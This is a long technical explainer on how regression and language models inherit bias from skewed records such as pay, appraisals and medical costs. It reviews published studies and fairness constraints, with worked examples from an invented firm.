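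A proxy may also consist of several inputs, none of which looks suspicious alone. Yeom and colleagues devised a test for this in linear models. They start from a model Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ and define a component P as any sum

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1.

A component can thus include all of one term, 70% of another and none of a third. It counts as a proxy for the protected attribute A if it passes two thresholds:

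association = Cov(P, A)² / (Var(P) × Var(A)) ≥ ε,
influence = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ) ≥ δ.

Association is the squared correlation between the component and the attribute, and influence measures how much the component moves the predictions. Both conditions matter, since an input that reveals gender perfectly does no harm if the model hardly uses it. To find proxies, an algorithm searches for the most influential component whose association is at least ε. The exact search can be hard to compute, so Yeom and colleagues also give an approximate version that always runs efficiently. This version never misses a proxy, but it can flag components that aren't proxies because it overestimates influence. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05, since an association of 0.05 already corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22.

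Yeom and colleagues tried the test on two policing datasets. The first came from the Chicago police, who scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting. The researchers did not have the scoring model, so they trained a linear model to imitate it, using its eight inputs and data on 290,085 people. Their model explained about 80% of the variance in the scores. They found only weak proxies for race. Among components with an association with race of at least 0.01, the maximum influence was 0.88, but among those with an association of at least 0.04, it was about 0.04. Much of that remaining influence came from the record of gang membership.

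The second dataset covered 1,994 US communities. After removing direct measures of race, Yeom and colleagues used 90 inputs to predict violent crime rates. A community's racial composition had an association of 0.48 with its actual crime rate and 0.65 with its predicted rate. One component that combined 58 of the inputs had an association of at least 0.85 with racial composition, while no single input exceeded 0.73, so deleting the input most closely associated with race would have done little to remove the bias.

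The test detects association with a protected attribute, not unfairness. In the firm, the group-blind rule 21.6 + 2.6 × years has an association of 0.2 with gender and an influence of 1. The fair rule, 30 + 2 × years, has the same association and influence. Yeom and colleagues let the user exempt one input whose use is justified. Exempting experience would clear the fair rule, but it would also clear the biased group-blind rule, because the exemption applies whether or not 2.6 per year is the right weight.

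### Essays, references and résumés

Text gives a model far more information than payroll data does. The admissions experiment by Isley and colleagues, in which biased scores nearly eliminated women from the simulated classes, used about 1,000 numbers for each application. Most were embeddings, numerical summaries that a language model produced from résumés, essays, reference letters and transcripts. The prediction model was a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

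To measure the model's bias, Isley and colleagues adapted a method from studies of hiring, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. They had language models prepare a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles and details such as membership of a fraternity or sorority. Bias is then the average difference between the scores that the prediction model gives to the two versions. If the evaluators' scores favour men by b points and penalise women by b points, and the size of the shift does not depend on anything else in the application, then

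bias learned from biased scores = bias learned from true scores + 2b × (p_male − p_female).

Here p_male is the average probability that an applicant is a man given the embedding of the male version, and p_female is the same probability for the female version. If the embeddings contained no information about gender, the two would be equal and the model would inherit none of the injected bias. The actual difference was 0.912. At b = 2.5 the formula gives −0.67 + 5 × 0.912, or about 3.9 points in favour of the male version, on a scale from 4 to 20. Isley and colleagues measured biases in their trained models that matched the formula almost exactly.

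They next replaced names and gendered words with neutral ones. Before this redaction, a model given one random man and one random woman distinguished them correctly 99.6% of the time. Afterwards it still did so 81.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Men and women evidently differ in what they have done and in how they and their referees write about it.

A redacted model always passes the test with male and female versions, because redaction turns both into the same neutral text. But it can still reproduce biased scores through whatever gender information remains. In the firm's group-blind model, for example, changing an applicant's gender does not change the prediction, yet 1.2 of the underpayment remains between the group averages. An employer who audits a model only by swapping names on applications would miss this bias.

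Isley and colleagues prefer choosing inputs for their relevance to taking everything and then trying to remove the bias. They drew up a rubric with the admissions staff, which gave their most accurate model its 396 features: 335 on academic record, 39 on reference letters, 14 on essays and 8 on work history. Language models then scored every application on each feature. A regression on these features showed practically no bias between male and female versions of the applications. At every level of injected bias, the class it admitted was also the most gender-balanced and had the highest true scores. It did better than both redaction and averaging each applicant's predictions over the male and female versions.

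This setting favoured the rubric. The admissions office that helped to design it also produced the "true" scores, so the rubric's features covered most of what had determined those scores. The injected bias also depended only on gender, whereas real evaluators may also undervalue particular activities. Isley and colleagues recognise this problem. If women do more public service, a model trained on scores biased against women can give public service too little weight, and including public service in the rubric will not prevent this. The firm's 2.6 per year is the same kind of error, but with too much weight instead of too little. A rubric also takes much time and expertise to build, and it leaves out group membership by design, even where that would be relevant, as it can be in medicine.

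The −0.67 in the formula is a reason not to read every gender difference in a model as a sign of biased records. It means that a model trained on the unaltered scores favoured the female version of an application. The scores do not seem to have been biased against men, because the difference practically disappeared when Isley and colleagues added the rubric features to the embeddings. Most likely, the embeddings missed something relevant on which women did better, and the model used signs of being a woman as a substitute for it. Isley and colleagues suggest that the same thing, and not only prejudiced records, might explain why Amazon's recruiting tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

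If the firm paid everyone fairly but its records contained gender and not experience, a regression would still estimate a deduction of 4 for women, because women there average two years less experience. That deduction would look just like underpayment, but correcting it calls for adding the missing input, whereas biased records may call for removing inputs.

### Which inputs to drop

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, whose example of arrests and neighbourhoods shows how an extra input can worsen predictions of the true outcome, give a rule for recognising such inputs. Let X be the inputs already in the model and Z the candidate. Let f(X, Z) be the best prediction of the recorded outcome Y that uses both. Measuring squared error against the true outcome Y*, they prove that

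error with Z − error without Z = E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(f(X, Z), Y* | X)].

The first two terms together equal the improvement in predicting the recorded outcome, which is never negative. The last term depends on whether Z moves predictions in the right direction for the true outcome. If Z moves them in the wrong direction, or in a direction unrelated to the true outcome, the expression is positive and the model is better without Z.

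This gives a simple rule for a single input Z that enters the prediction linearly. Z should be dropped if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, it is correlated with the recorded outcome but is either uncorrelated with the true outcome or correlated with it in the opposite direction. Gender in the firm meets this condition because, among people with equal experience, it affects recorded pay but not fair pay. Experience raises both, so the rule gives no reason to drop it.

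Dropping an input always helps when its associations with the true and recorded outcomes have opposite signs, but it can help in other cases too. Suppose a certificate makes an employee's work worth 1 more, but managers overrate it and pay 3 more. A model that includes the certificate overvalues it by 2, and one that excludes it undervalues it by 1, so excluding it is better. If the certificate were really worth 2, including it would be better. Under the formula for the linear case, dropping an input helps if its association with the true outcome is less than half its association with the recorded one.

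Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the idea to 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county. Nobody knows how many of these people actually reoffended, so they simulated offending under a range of assumptions. When they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others with the same age and arrest record, the model without location predicted offending better. When they assumed that these people were more likely to offend, by a large enough margin, the model with location did better. The arrest data alone could not show which assumption was right.

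A second dataset, on selecting patients for a programme of extra medical care, included a measure closer to the true outcome. Two models learned to predict future medical costs, one from 150 inputs and the other from 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details such as race. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it also enrolled more Black patients. The data were synthetic, built to resemble the confidential originals.

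The rule depends on a correlation with the true outcome, which is normally unobserved. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small group, even one too small to train a model on, and using those measurements to choose the inputs. If the firm had independent valuations of a sample of its employees' work, it could compare models against those valuations instead of against payroll data.

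## Evidence from appraisals, pay, health costs and language models

In the invented firm, fair pay follows a stated formula. No real employer has such a formula, so researchers who suspect that a record is biased must compare it with a second measure, such as an employee's later performance or a patient's blood tests. They must also show both that the recorded values are too low for one group and that a model trained on them makes predictions that are too low for the same group. Studies of appraisals and pay mostly establish the first point. Audits of language models find unequal advice but can't connect it to particular records. One study of a health-care algorithm established both points, because the researchers could examine the model, its training target and the patients' health.

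### Ratings of performance and potential

*“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) studied 29,809 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain from 2011 to 2015. Each year, managers rated every employee from 1 to 3 on both past performance and potential, meaning what the person could contribute in future. Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top rating for performance, but 28% less likely to get the top rating for potential. About 11.0% of women were promoted in a given year, compared with 12.6% of men, and the difference in potential ratings accounted for roughly half of that gap.

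The firm intended its potential ratings as forecasts, so they can be checked against later results. Among men and women with the same performance and potential ratings in one year, the women earned higher performance ratings the next year and were less likely to leave the firm. Yet managers continued to rate the women's potential lower than that of comparable men. If potential means future contribution, these ratings have label bias against women.

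The average differences between women's and men's ratings are small. In *Supplemental Appendix for "Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2025), women's potential ratings are about 0.08 points lower, where the average rating is 1.43. Their next performance ratings are about 0.03 points higher than those of men with the same current ratings. But promotion depends heavily on potential ratings. Going from 2 to 3 on potential raised an employee's yearly chance of promotion by about 9 percentage points, while the same step on performance raised it by about 3.

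Benson and colleagues think it unlikely that managers inflated women's performance ratings, although these ratings are opinions too. Managers did not show employees their ratings, so a generous score could not have raised anyone's morale, and a high performance rating improved women's chances of promotion about as much as men's. Sales figures provide a more direct check for 1,062 workers, for whom the firm had recorded both ratings and sales per hour relative to a centrally set target. Women in this group did better than men against their targets and received higher performance ratings, but their potential ratings were 0.12 points lower.

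Benson, Li and Shue (2025), in *Data and Code for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, point to stereotyping and attempts to retain staff as reasons managers rated women's potential lower. Men were more likely than women to leave after the firm passed them over for promotion, and managers seem to have given higher potential ratings to people they feared losing. According to the appendix, managers' estimates of the risk that an employee would leave explain 12% to 14% of the gender gap in potential ratings. To that extent, the ratings reflect efforts to retain staff rather than judgements of potential, and a developer who had only the ratings could not separate the two.

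This study shows bias in the record but not a model inheriting it, because nobody trained a prediction model. Benson and colleagues simulated two changes that the developer of a promotion model might consider. Ignoring both gender and potential ratings almost closed the promotion gap, but the people promoted would have performed less well on average, because potential ratings contain useful information despite their bias. Raising the potential ratings of women who had the top performance rating closed the gap and also improved the expected performance of those promoted. However, this change requires using gender, which brings legal difficulties, and managers might respond by rating women lower.

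Pay can differ by gender and race even when performance ratings do not. Castilla (2008), in *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy in Organizational Careers*, examined a large American service organisation in which supervisors appraised employees and someone else later used the appraisals to decide raises. After controlling for job and work unit, he found that women and minority employees did not get lower starting salaries or ratings than white men. But their salaries grew more slowly than those of white men with the same ratings, job, work unit, supervisor, education and experience.

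The two outcomes come from the same personnel files, yet a model trained on one would behave differently from a model trained on the other. A model of ratings would have little group difference to learn within a job. A model of salary growth could learn the smaller raises, and adding ratings to its inputs would not remove them, since the difference remains among people with equal ratings. An auditor who checked only the appraisals would therefore miss the problem. (Castilla is careful to say that he tested whether the organisation rewarded its own merit scores consistently, not whether the scores were fair.)

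In an experiment, researchers write the employees' files themselves, so they can rule out unrecorded differences between the people being compared, which field studies can never do. In *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations*, Castilla and Benard asked 445 people with managerial experience to recommend bonuses, promotions and dismissals for invented employees. Participants favoured men over equally performing women more strongly when the company's stated culture emphasised merit. An employer's commitment to rewarding merit is therefore not good evidence that its pay records are free of bias.

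### From past pay to new offers

In the retail chain that Benson and colleagues studied, women earned about 12% less than men overall, but only 3.7% less than men at the same job level. Women held 56% of entry-level store jobs, 35% of store manager posts and 14% of district manager posts, and this difference in level accounted for most of the pay gap. A salary model that used job level as an input would therefore attribute most of the gap to seniority and might look nearly fair. But the potential ratings had influenced who reached each level, so part of the difference in seniority would itself be a result of the bias.

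Previous salary can similarly carry a pay gap from one employer to the next. Several US states and cities have banned employers from asking applicants about past pay, which makes this testable. If employers had been basing offers on past pay that was unfairly low for some groups, hiding it should raise those groups' offers. Bessen, Meng and Denk (2020), in *Perpetuating Inequality*, compared places that introduced bans with places that did not. After a ban, pay rose for people who changed jobs, and it rose more for women and Black workers. Hansen and McNichols (2020), in *Information and the Persistence of the Gender Wage Gap*, studied California's ban and found a small rise in women's earnings relative to men's.

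This is fairly good evidence that past pay had been holding down some people's offers. But Bessen, Meng and Denk found that after the bans employers also stated pay in more of their job advertisements, which may itself have helped applicants who would otherwise have asked for too little. Applicants can usually still volunteer their old salary, so the comparison probably understates the effect of complete secrecy.

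People made the offers in these studies, but a regression model with previous salary among its inputs automatically bases new pay on old pay, which the bans try to stop employers from doing. In the invented firm, such a model repeated the old underpayment in full even though its coefficient on gender was zero.

### A health-care model that predicted costs

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many hospitals and insurers use a commercial model to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used model at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The model predicted each patient's medical costs for the year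 from the previous year's insurance claims, without race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the recorded outcome was cost. Although sicker people cost more on average, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They suggest several reasons, including poverty, poor transport, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

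The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Black patients at the median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the model was badly biased as a guide to illness. Black patients at the threshold for automatic selection had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same scores.

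Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Comparing the groups' averages would have been misleading. Black patients cost more than White patients overall, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, because they were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses compared with 1.2. Their average score was also slightly higher. Requiring the model to give both groups the same average score would therefore have lowered Black patients' scores, which should have been raised to reflect their health.

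Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the outcome. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. The middle columns give these patients' share of all costs and of all active chronic conditions, as percentages.

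| Outcome the model predicted | Share of total costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Every model was reasonably good at finding both expensive and ill patients, so a developer could have justified predicting any of the three outcomes. But the share of Black patients in the selected group nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

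The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They kept the same inputs, sample and training process and didn't impose a fairness constraint.

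Doctors' judgement corrected much less of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference well within chance. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 26.9%.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with another method in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. They estimated how much data a small neural network would need to learn the patterns in each group's records, and treated a difference between the groups as a warning about the chosen outcome. Among patients marked as high-risk by cost measures, the estimates for Black and White patients differed clearly. When chronic conditions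 defined high risk instead, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The method needed only 1,024 patients, so it could serve as an early check, but it measures only how similar the two groups' records are and does not measure how ill the patients are.

Chronic conditions are also an imperfect outcome. A condition is recorded only if someone diagnoses it, and people who seldom see a doctor are more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses. If this affects Black patients more, even the model trained on chronic conditions will understate their needs. The study shows that chronic conditions were a much less biased outcome than costs, which is enough to justify the change, but they are still not equal to Y*.

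### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's experimental recruiting tool is a famous example of a model that learned bias from employment records, but almost all the public evidence about it comes from one Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. The October 2018 article relied on five anonymous people who knew the project. They said that a team began building the tool in 2014 to score applicants from one to five stars, and trained it on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool disadvantaged women for technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges.

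Amazon's engineers made the tool neutral towards those terms but could not rule out that it discriminated in other ways, and the company eventually disbanded the team. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations but had not relied on them alone.

Amazon has never published the model, the data or the size of the penalty. The article also doesn't explain exactly what outcome the model learned to predict, which is the most important missing detail. To mark women down, the model must have learned to associate their résumés with worse outcomes, and a shortage of women in the data isn't enough by itself to cause that. Past hiring decisions could have caused it, but so could the lack of a relevant input. The reports support the claim that a model penalised signs of being a woman, but they don't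 establish that it learned this from prejudiced decisions or that any applicant lost a job because of it.

### Salary advice from language models

Much salary advice now comes from general-purpose language models, which learn from large collections of text instead of one firm's payroll. Auditors therefore have no single recorded outcome to compare with a fair one. Instead, they send a model requests that are identical except for signs of the person's gender and compare the answers. They don't need to know the fair salary, because candidates who differ only in gender should get the same figure.

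Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent language models 86,000 queries about job negotiations. The first 6,000 were open-ended requests in which the user stated their gender, age and occupation. The advice to men was $2,408 higher on average. The other 80,000, divided equally among four models, indicated gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. The average gap across the four models was $5,820, but Born and colleagues put little weight on it because the models differed so much.

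The models were also more likely to rank remote work and parental leave highly for women, and stock options and help with relocation highly for men. Born and colleagues had 500 American adults rate how strongly they associated each of the 25 possible terms with being a breadwinner or a caregiver. These ratings had a correlation of −0.71 with the differences in the models' advice to men and women, although the prompts didn't mention anyone's family or preferences.

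Born and colleagues argue that even if the models were only predicting what men and women tend to want, it is still discrimination to apply a group average, however accurate, to someone who has expressed no preference. They add that workplaces and expectations about childcare shaped those preferences. Preferences also explain the salary figures less well than the ranking of benefits, because a woman may well care more than a man about parental leave but is unlikely to prefer a lower salary for its own sake.

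Results from other audits are more mixed. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked four older models what starting salary a candidate in Denver should request. They varied the candidate's sex, ethnicity or migrant status across five fields and two levels of seniority. The advice differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons between groups, whereas chance alone would produce about 20 significant differences at the usual 5% threshold. Only a tenth of the comparisons were between men and women, so most of the 111 differences were between other groups.

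The same study shows how much an audit's result depends on the task. When Sorokovikova and colleagues told the models to answer exam questions as members of different groups, only 5 of 720 comparisons were significant, and only 2 remained so after correction for the number of tests. An auditor who used only this task might have concluded that the models were unbiased. But when the models were asked to mark a user's answer, all the significant differences favoured women. The models were more likely to call a woman's answer correct even when it was wrong.

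In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns and asked each model how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Across all models, women were about 14% more likely to get the job than men with identical résumés, and the models generally rated women as more qualified. Yet all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. The most extreme result was in consulting jobs, where one model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men, but with all industries combined, the gap was under 3 cents. Telling the models to treat candidates fairly, or to give reasons, did not reliably reduce the bias.

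These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their results can't be compared directly with those of Born and colleagues. GPT-4 showed no pay gap against women and the much newer GPT-5.4-mini did, but the two audits also used different prompts, jobs and candidates. The difference therefore doesn't show that newer models have become more biased, or that the older ones were fair in general. An equal answer for two otherwise identical people also doesn't rule out bias through proxies such as career breaks, a limitation shared by name-swapping audits of recruitment models.

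None of these audits shows that a model inherited its bias from historical records. Inheritance is plausible, since the text that models learn from describes a world in which women earn less, but Born and colleagues state that their design cannot locate the source. The difference might come from the original training text, later training on human feedback, the developer's hidden instructions, or the way the model generates its answers. Gerszberg and colleagues' results make simple inheritance less plausible, because a model that only copied past discrimination would be unlikely to favour women in hiring and men in pay. They speculate that some models overcompensate when a question looks like a test of bias.

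Tracing the cause would require changing the training data and observing how the advice changes. Isley and colleagues did this for admissions by adding a known bias to evaluators' scores and measuring how much of it their regression models learned. Nobody outside the major developers can easily do the same with a large language model. The audits also don't measure whether users follow the advice or earn less as a result.

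### The datasets behind fair regression

Researchers who propose fairness constraints for regression seldom have data as rich as the hospital's. They usually test their methods on public datasets, most often Communities and Crime, Law School and an income dataset from US census surveys.

Yeom and colleagues looked for proxies for race in Communities and Crime, a dataset of American communities. It combines figures from the 1990 census, a survey of police departments and crime statistics from 1995, and is used to predict the number of violent crimes per resident. Each row describes a community rather than a person, so researchers form groups by racial composition, for instance by separating communities with a large share of Black residents from the others. The recorded outcome is crime known to the police, which depends on how often people report crimes and how officers classify them. The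 dataset omits some cities, many of them in the Midwest, because of disagreements over how to count rapes.

The Law School dataset comes from a national study of students who entered American law schools in 1991. Researchers typically use about 20,000 records to predict students' grades from data such as admission test scores, with race or gender as the protected attribute. Whether these grades are fair depends on one's view of the unequal schooling that came before them. The dataset also covers only admitted students.

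The best-known census dataset, often called Adult, contains 48,842 records from a 1994 survey. It records only whether each person earned more than $50,000, so it suits yes-or-no prediction better than regression. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) offers a replacement drawn from newer surveys that give income in dollars, so a model can learn to predict the amount. But people's incomes still reflect any unfairness that affected their pay, and the surveys contain no measure of what they should have earned.

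All three datasets contain Y but not Y*, so a researcher can measure how far a constraint narrows the gap between groups and how much it increases error in predicting Y, but not whether the new predictions are fairer. Datasets that include both a biased outcome and the true one are rare. Suppose a paper reports that its method halved the gap in predicted grades with little loss of accuracy. The figures would be the same whether none of the gap was unfair, in which case the method introduced a bias, or all of it was, in which case the method removed only half of the bias.

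## Requiring equal average predictions

Equal means is the constraint that the average prediction is the same in every group. For men and women it reads

E[f | A = man] = E[f | A = woman].

This condition does not use the recorded outcome Y, which is an advantage when the records are suspect. The firm's biased salary model passes a comparison of errors by gender, but its average predictions of 50 and 40 violate equal means. *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (Scutari, Panero and Proissl, 2021) defends such constraints because historical data are often biased, and a criterion that a model can satisfy by matching the data perfectly would carry that bias into future decisions.

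Wei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS*, call the constraint mean parity, and other researchers call it weak demographic parity or a mean difference of zero. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group, so every model that satisfies it also has equal means. The reverse holds for yes-or-no predictions with two groups, because the share of yeses determines the whole distribution. It does not hold for predicted salaries, which can have the same average in two groups but very different spreads.

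### The constrained least-squares solution

A linear model predicts xᵀβ, where x lists a person's inputs, including a constant 1 for the intercept, and β lists the coefficients. The gap between the groups' average predictions is dᵀβ, where d is the difference between their average inputs. The task is therefore to

minimise Σ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)² subject to dᵀβ = 0.

Calders and colleagues derived the solution analytically, and Du and colleagues later did the same for their model with a correction for selective hiring. The usual tool is a Lagrange multiplier λ, which adds the constraint to the quantity being minimised. Setting the derivative to zero gives

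β = β̂ − λ(XᵀX)⁻¹d,

where X is the table of everyone's inputs and β̂ is the ordinary least-squares solution. Substituting this into dᵀβ = 0 gives the multiplier:

λ = dᵀβ̂ / (dᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹d).

The numerator is the gap in the ordinary model's predictions, so a model without a gap needs no correction. The vector (XᵀX)⁻¹d is proportional to the coefficients of a regression that predicts group membership from the inputs. The correction therefore mainly changes the coefficients of inputs that help predict the group.

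In the invented firm, the inputs are the constant, years of experience, and a 1 for women. Subtracting men's averages from women's gives d = (0, −2, 1). The ordinary coefficients are (30, 2, −6), which produce a gap of −10. The constrained solution is (25, 2, 4), or

predicted pay = 25 + 2 × years + 4 (if the person is a woman).

A year of experience still adds 2 to the prediction, but the model now adds 4 for women instead of deducting 6. This offsets the two fewer years of experience that women have on average, so the average prediction is 45 for both groups. At nine years' experience, the model predicts 43 for a man and 47 for a woman, while fair pay is 48 for both.

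The constraint closes too much of the gap, because it removes the 4 due to experience as well as the 6 due to underpayment. A man now gets 4 less than a woman with the same experience. He could call that disparate treatment with better reason than if the firm had only restored the 6 missing from women's pay.

Predicted pay is also still too low on average. Adding the same amount to everyone's prediction does not change the gap between the groups, so least squares still matches the payroll's average of 45, which is 3 below average fair pay. The squared error against fair pay is 13, of which 9 comes from the low average and 4 from erasing the difference due to experience. That is better than the unconstrained model's 18 but worse than the 10.8 from just deleting gender. The shared average also depends on the proportion of women on the staff. If women made up a fifth of the staff instead of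 half, both groups' predictions would average 48, although nobody's fair pay would have changed.

Calders and colleagues tested their constraints on crime prediction and on batch effects, and report that they controlled the attribute's effect. A batch effect is a systematic difference between sets of measurements, for instance because a laboratory used two machines. If the laboratory assigns samples to machines at random, the true averages are equal apart from random variation, so requiring equal means is the right correction. In crime prediction, the true rates may differ between groups even if police records exaggerate the difference, so requiring equal means may not be the right correction.

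### Equal means without gender as an input

The firm may not want to use gender as an input, for legal reasons. Without it, a rule of the form a + b × years gives men and women equal average predictions only if b is zero, since men average ten years of experience and women eight. The model must then predict 45 for everyone, regardless of experience.

With more inputs, a group-blind model can usually satisfy equal means and still distinguish between people. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, calculate the smallest possible increase in squared error:

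extra error = p₀p₁Δ² / R².

Here p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population, Δ is the gap between the groups' averages in the best unconstrained predictions, and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the inputs explain. The same formula holds for linear models, with Δ taken from the best linear predictions. The firm's group-blind model has a gap of 5.2 and an R² of 0.2, so the constraint raises its mean squared error by 0.25 × 5.2² / 0.2 = 33.8. With gender as an input, the gap is 10 and R² is 1, so the increase is 25. Both figures measure error in predicting the pay recorded in the payroll, not fair pay.

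When a model can't use group membership directly, the correction that sacrifices the least accuracy estimates each person's probability of belonging to the lower-scoring group and raises their prediction in proportion to it. The model therefore equalizes the group means by using proxies for membership. For example, a man with a career break might get part of the increase meant for women, and a woman whose file looks like a typical man's might get none.

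The loss of accuracy grows with the square of the amount of the gap removed, so removing half the gap loses only a quarter as much accuracy as removing all of it. Wei and colleagues derive the same quadratic trade-off and show that the best compromise is a weighted average of the unconstrained and the fully constrained model, with a single weight that the developer chooses.

Hounzinhin and colleagues are sceptical of requiring equal average predictions where the gap in outcomes is real. They study tutoring software that predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly. If one group is behind, equal average predictions make the software overestimate that group. Software that offers help when predicted success is low will then offer these students less help, and it may end their practice too early. In one neural network, removing the gap in average predictions added only 0.021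 on average to the Brier score, the mean squared error of a predicted probability. But the added error runs in one direction for each group, and the students who are behind are overestimated. Equal average scores would have harmed Black patients in a similar way under the hospital algorithm that predicted costs.

### Removing the group difference from the inputs

Komiyama and Shimao (2017), in *Two-stage Algorithm for Fairness-aware Machine Learning*, change the inputs instead of constraining the coefficients. They adapted the idea from two-stage least squares, a standard method in economics. Applied to the firm, it works as follows:

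1. Regress each input on the protected attribute. For gender this simply gives each group's average, which is 10 years of experience for men and 8 for women.
2. Subtract that prediction from each person's actual value and keep the remainder, u. A man with nine years gets −1 and a woman with nine years gets +1.
3. Train a model to predict recorded pay from u. The result is 45 + 2u.
4. For a new applicant, calculate u from the averages found in the first step, then apply the model. The man gets 43 and the woman 47.

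These predictions are the same as before. When both stages use ordinary linear regression, the method is equivalent to constrained least squares with gender among the inputs. The fourth step requires each applicant's gender, and applicants of different genders with equal experience still get different offers. The model trained in the third step might look group-blind to an auditor because it has no coefficient on gender.

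The method handles several protected attributes at once, including numerical ones such as age, and developers can leave chosen explanatory variables unadjusted. If they adjust every input and the second model is linear, its predictions become uncorrelated with the protected attribute as the dataset grows, so if the attribute has only two groups, their average predictions become equal.

Other kinds of second model need the stronger assumption that the attribute shifts the inputs without changing the shape of their distribution. Komiyama and Shimao show that this assumption fails for unemployment in Communities and Crime and for age in the Adult dataset. Suppose half the men in a firm have four years more experience than the men's average and half have four years less, while each woman is only one year above or below the women's average. A decision tree that adds 10 to the prediction for anyone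 more than three years above their group's average would do so for half the men and no women, so a gap of 5 between the groups' average predictions would reappear.

### Limiting the share of variance

Equal means is an all-or-nothing condition, and an employer may want to reduce the influence of gender without removing it completely. Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints*, let the developer set the limit. They write the prediction as

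ŷ = sα + uβ,

where s is the protected attribute, u is the remainder of the inputs from the two-stage method, and all variables have an average of zero. Since s and u are uncorrelated, the variance of the predictions is the sum of two parts, and the constraint limits the attribute's part:

Var(sα) / Var(ŷ) ≤ ε.

Setting ε to zero makes the average predictions equal across the two groups of a binary attribute, and setting it to one imposes no limit. In the firm's unconstrained model, gender accounts for 25 of a total variance of 41, or 61%. In fair pay, it accounts for 4 of a total variance of 20, or 20%.

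The constraint is awkward to optimise under because standard optimisers rely on the average of two permitted models also being permitted, and here it may not be. Suppose one model adds 1 for each unit of u, another subtracts 1, and both make the same modest use of gender. Averaging them cancels u, so gender accounts for all the remaining variance. Komiyama and colleagues solve this by enlarging the set of permitted models to include the averages, and they prove that the best solution of the larger problem also yields the best solution of the original.

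If the firm sets the limit at 20%, this method produces a gap of 5.2 and a value of 2.6 per year of experience, the same as the group-blind model. The limit applies to a ratio, so a model can meet it by relying less on gender or by making its predictions vary more for other reasons. The lowest-error solution does both, which in the firm's case means overvaluing experience.

Scutari and colleagues propose a simpler method that avoids this side effect. They put a ridge penalty on the protected attribute's coefficient alone:

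minimise E[(Y − sα − uβ)²] + λα².

Because s and u are uncorrelated, β keeps its ordinary value whatever the penalty, and only α shrinks. In the firm, α is −2.5 / (0.25 + λ). With no penalty this is −10, the full recorded gap. A penalty of 0.375 reduces it to −4, which brings gender's share of the variance to 20%, and the model becomes

predicted pay = 27 + 2 × years

for men and women alike. The table compares the models when all of them have access to gender.

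| Model | Man, 9 years | Woman, 9 years | Gap in averages | Squared error against payroll | Squared error against fair pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 48 | 42 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Equal means | 43 | 47 | 0 | 25 | 13 |
| 20% limit, Komiyama and colleagues | 45 | 45 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
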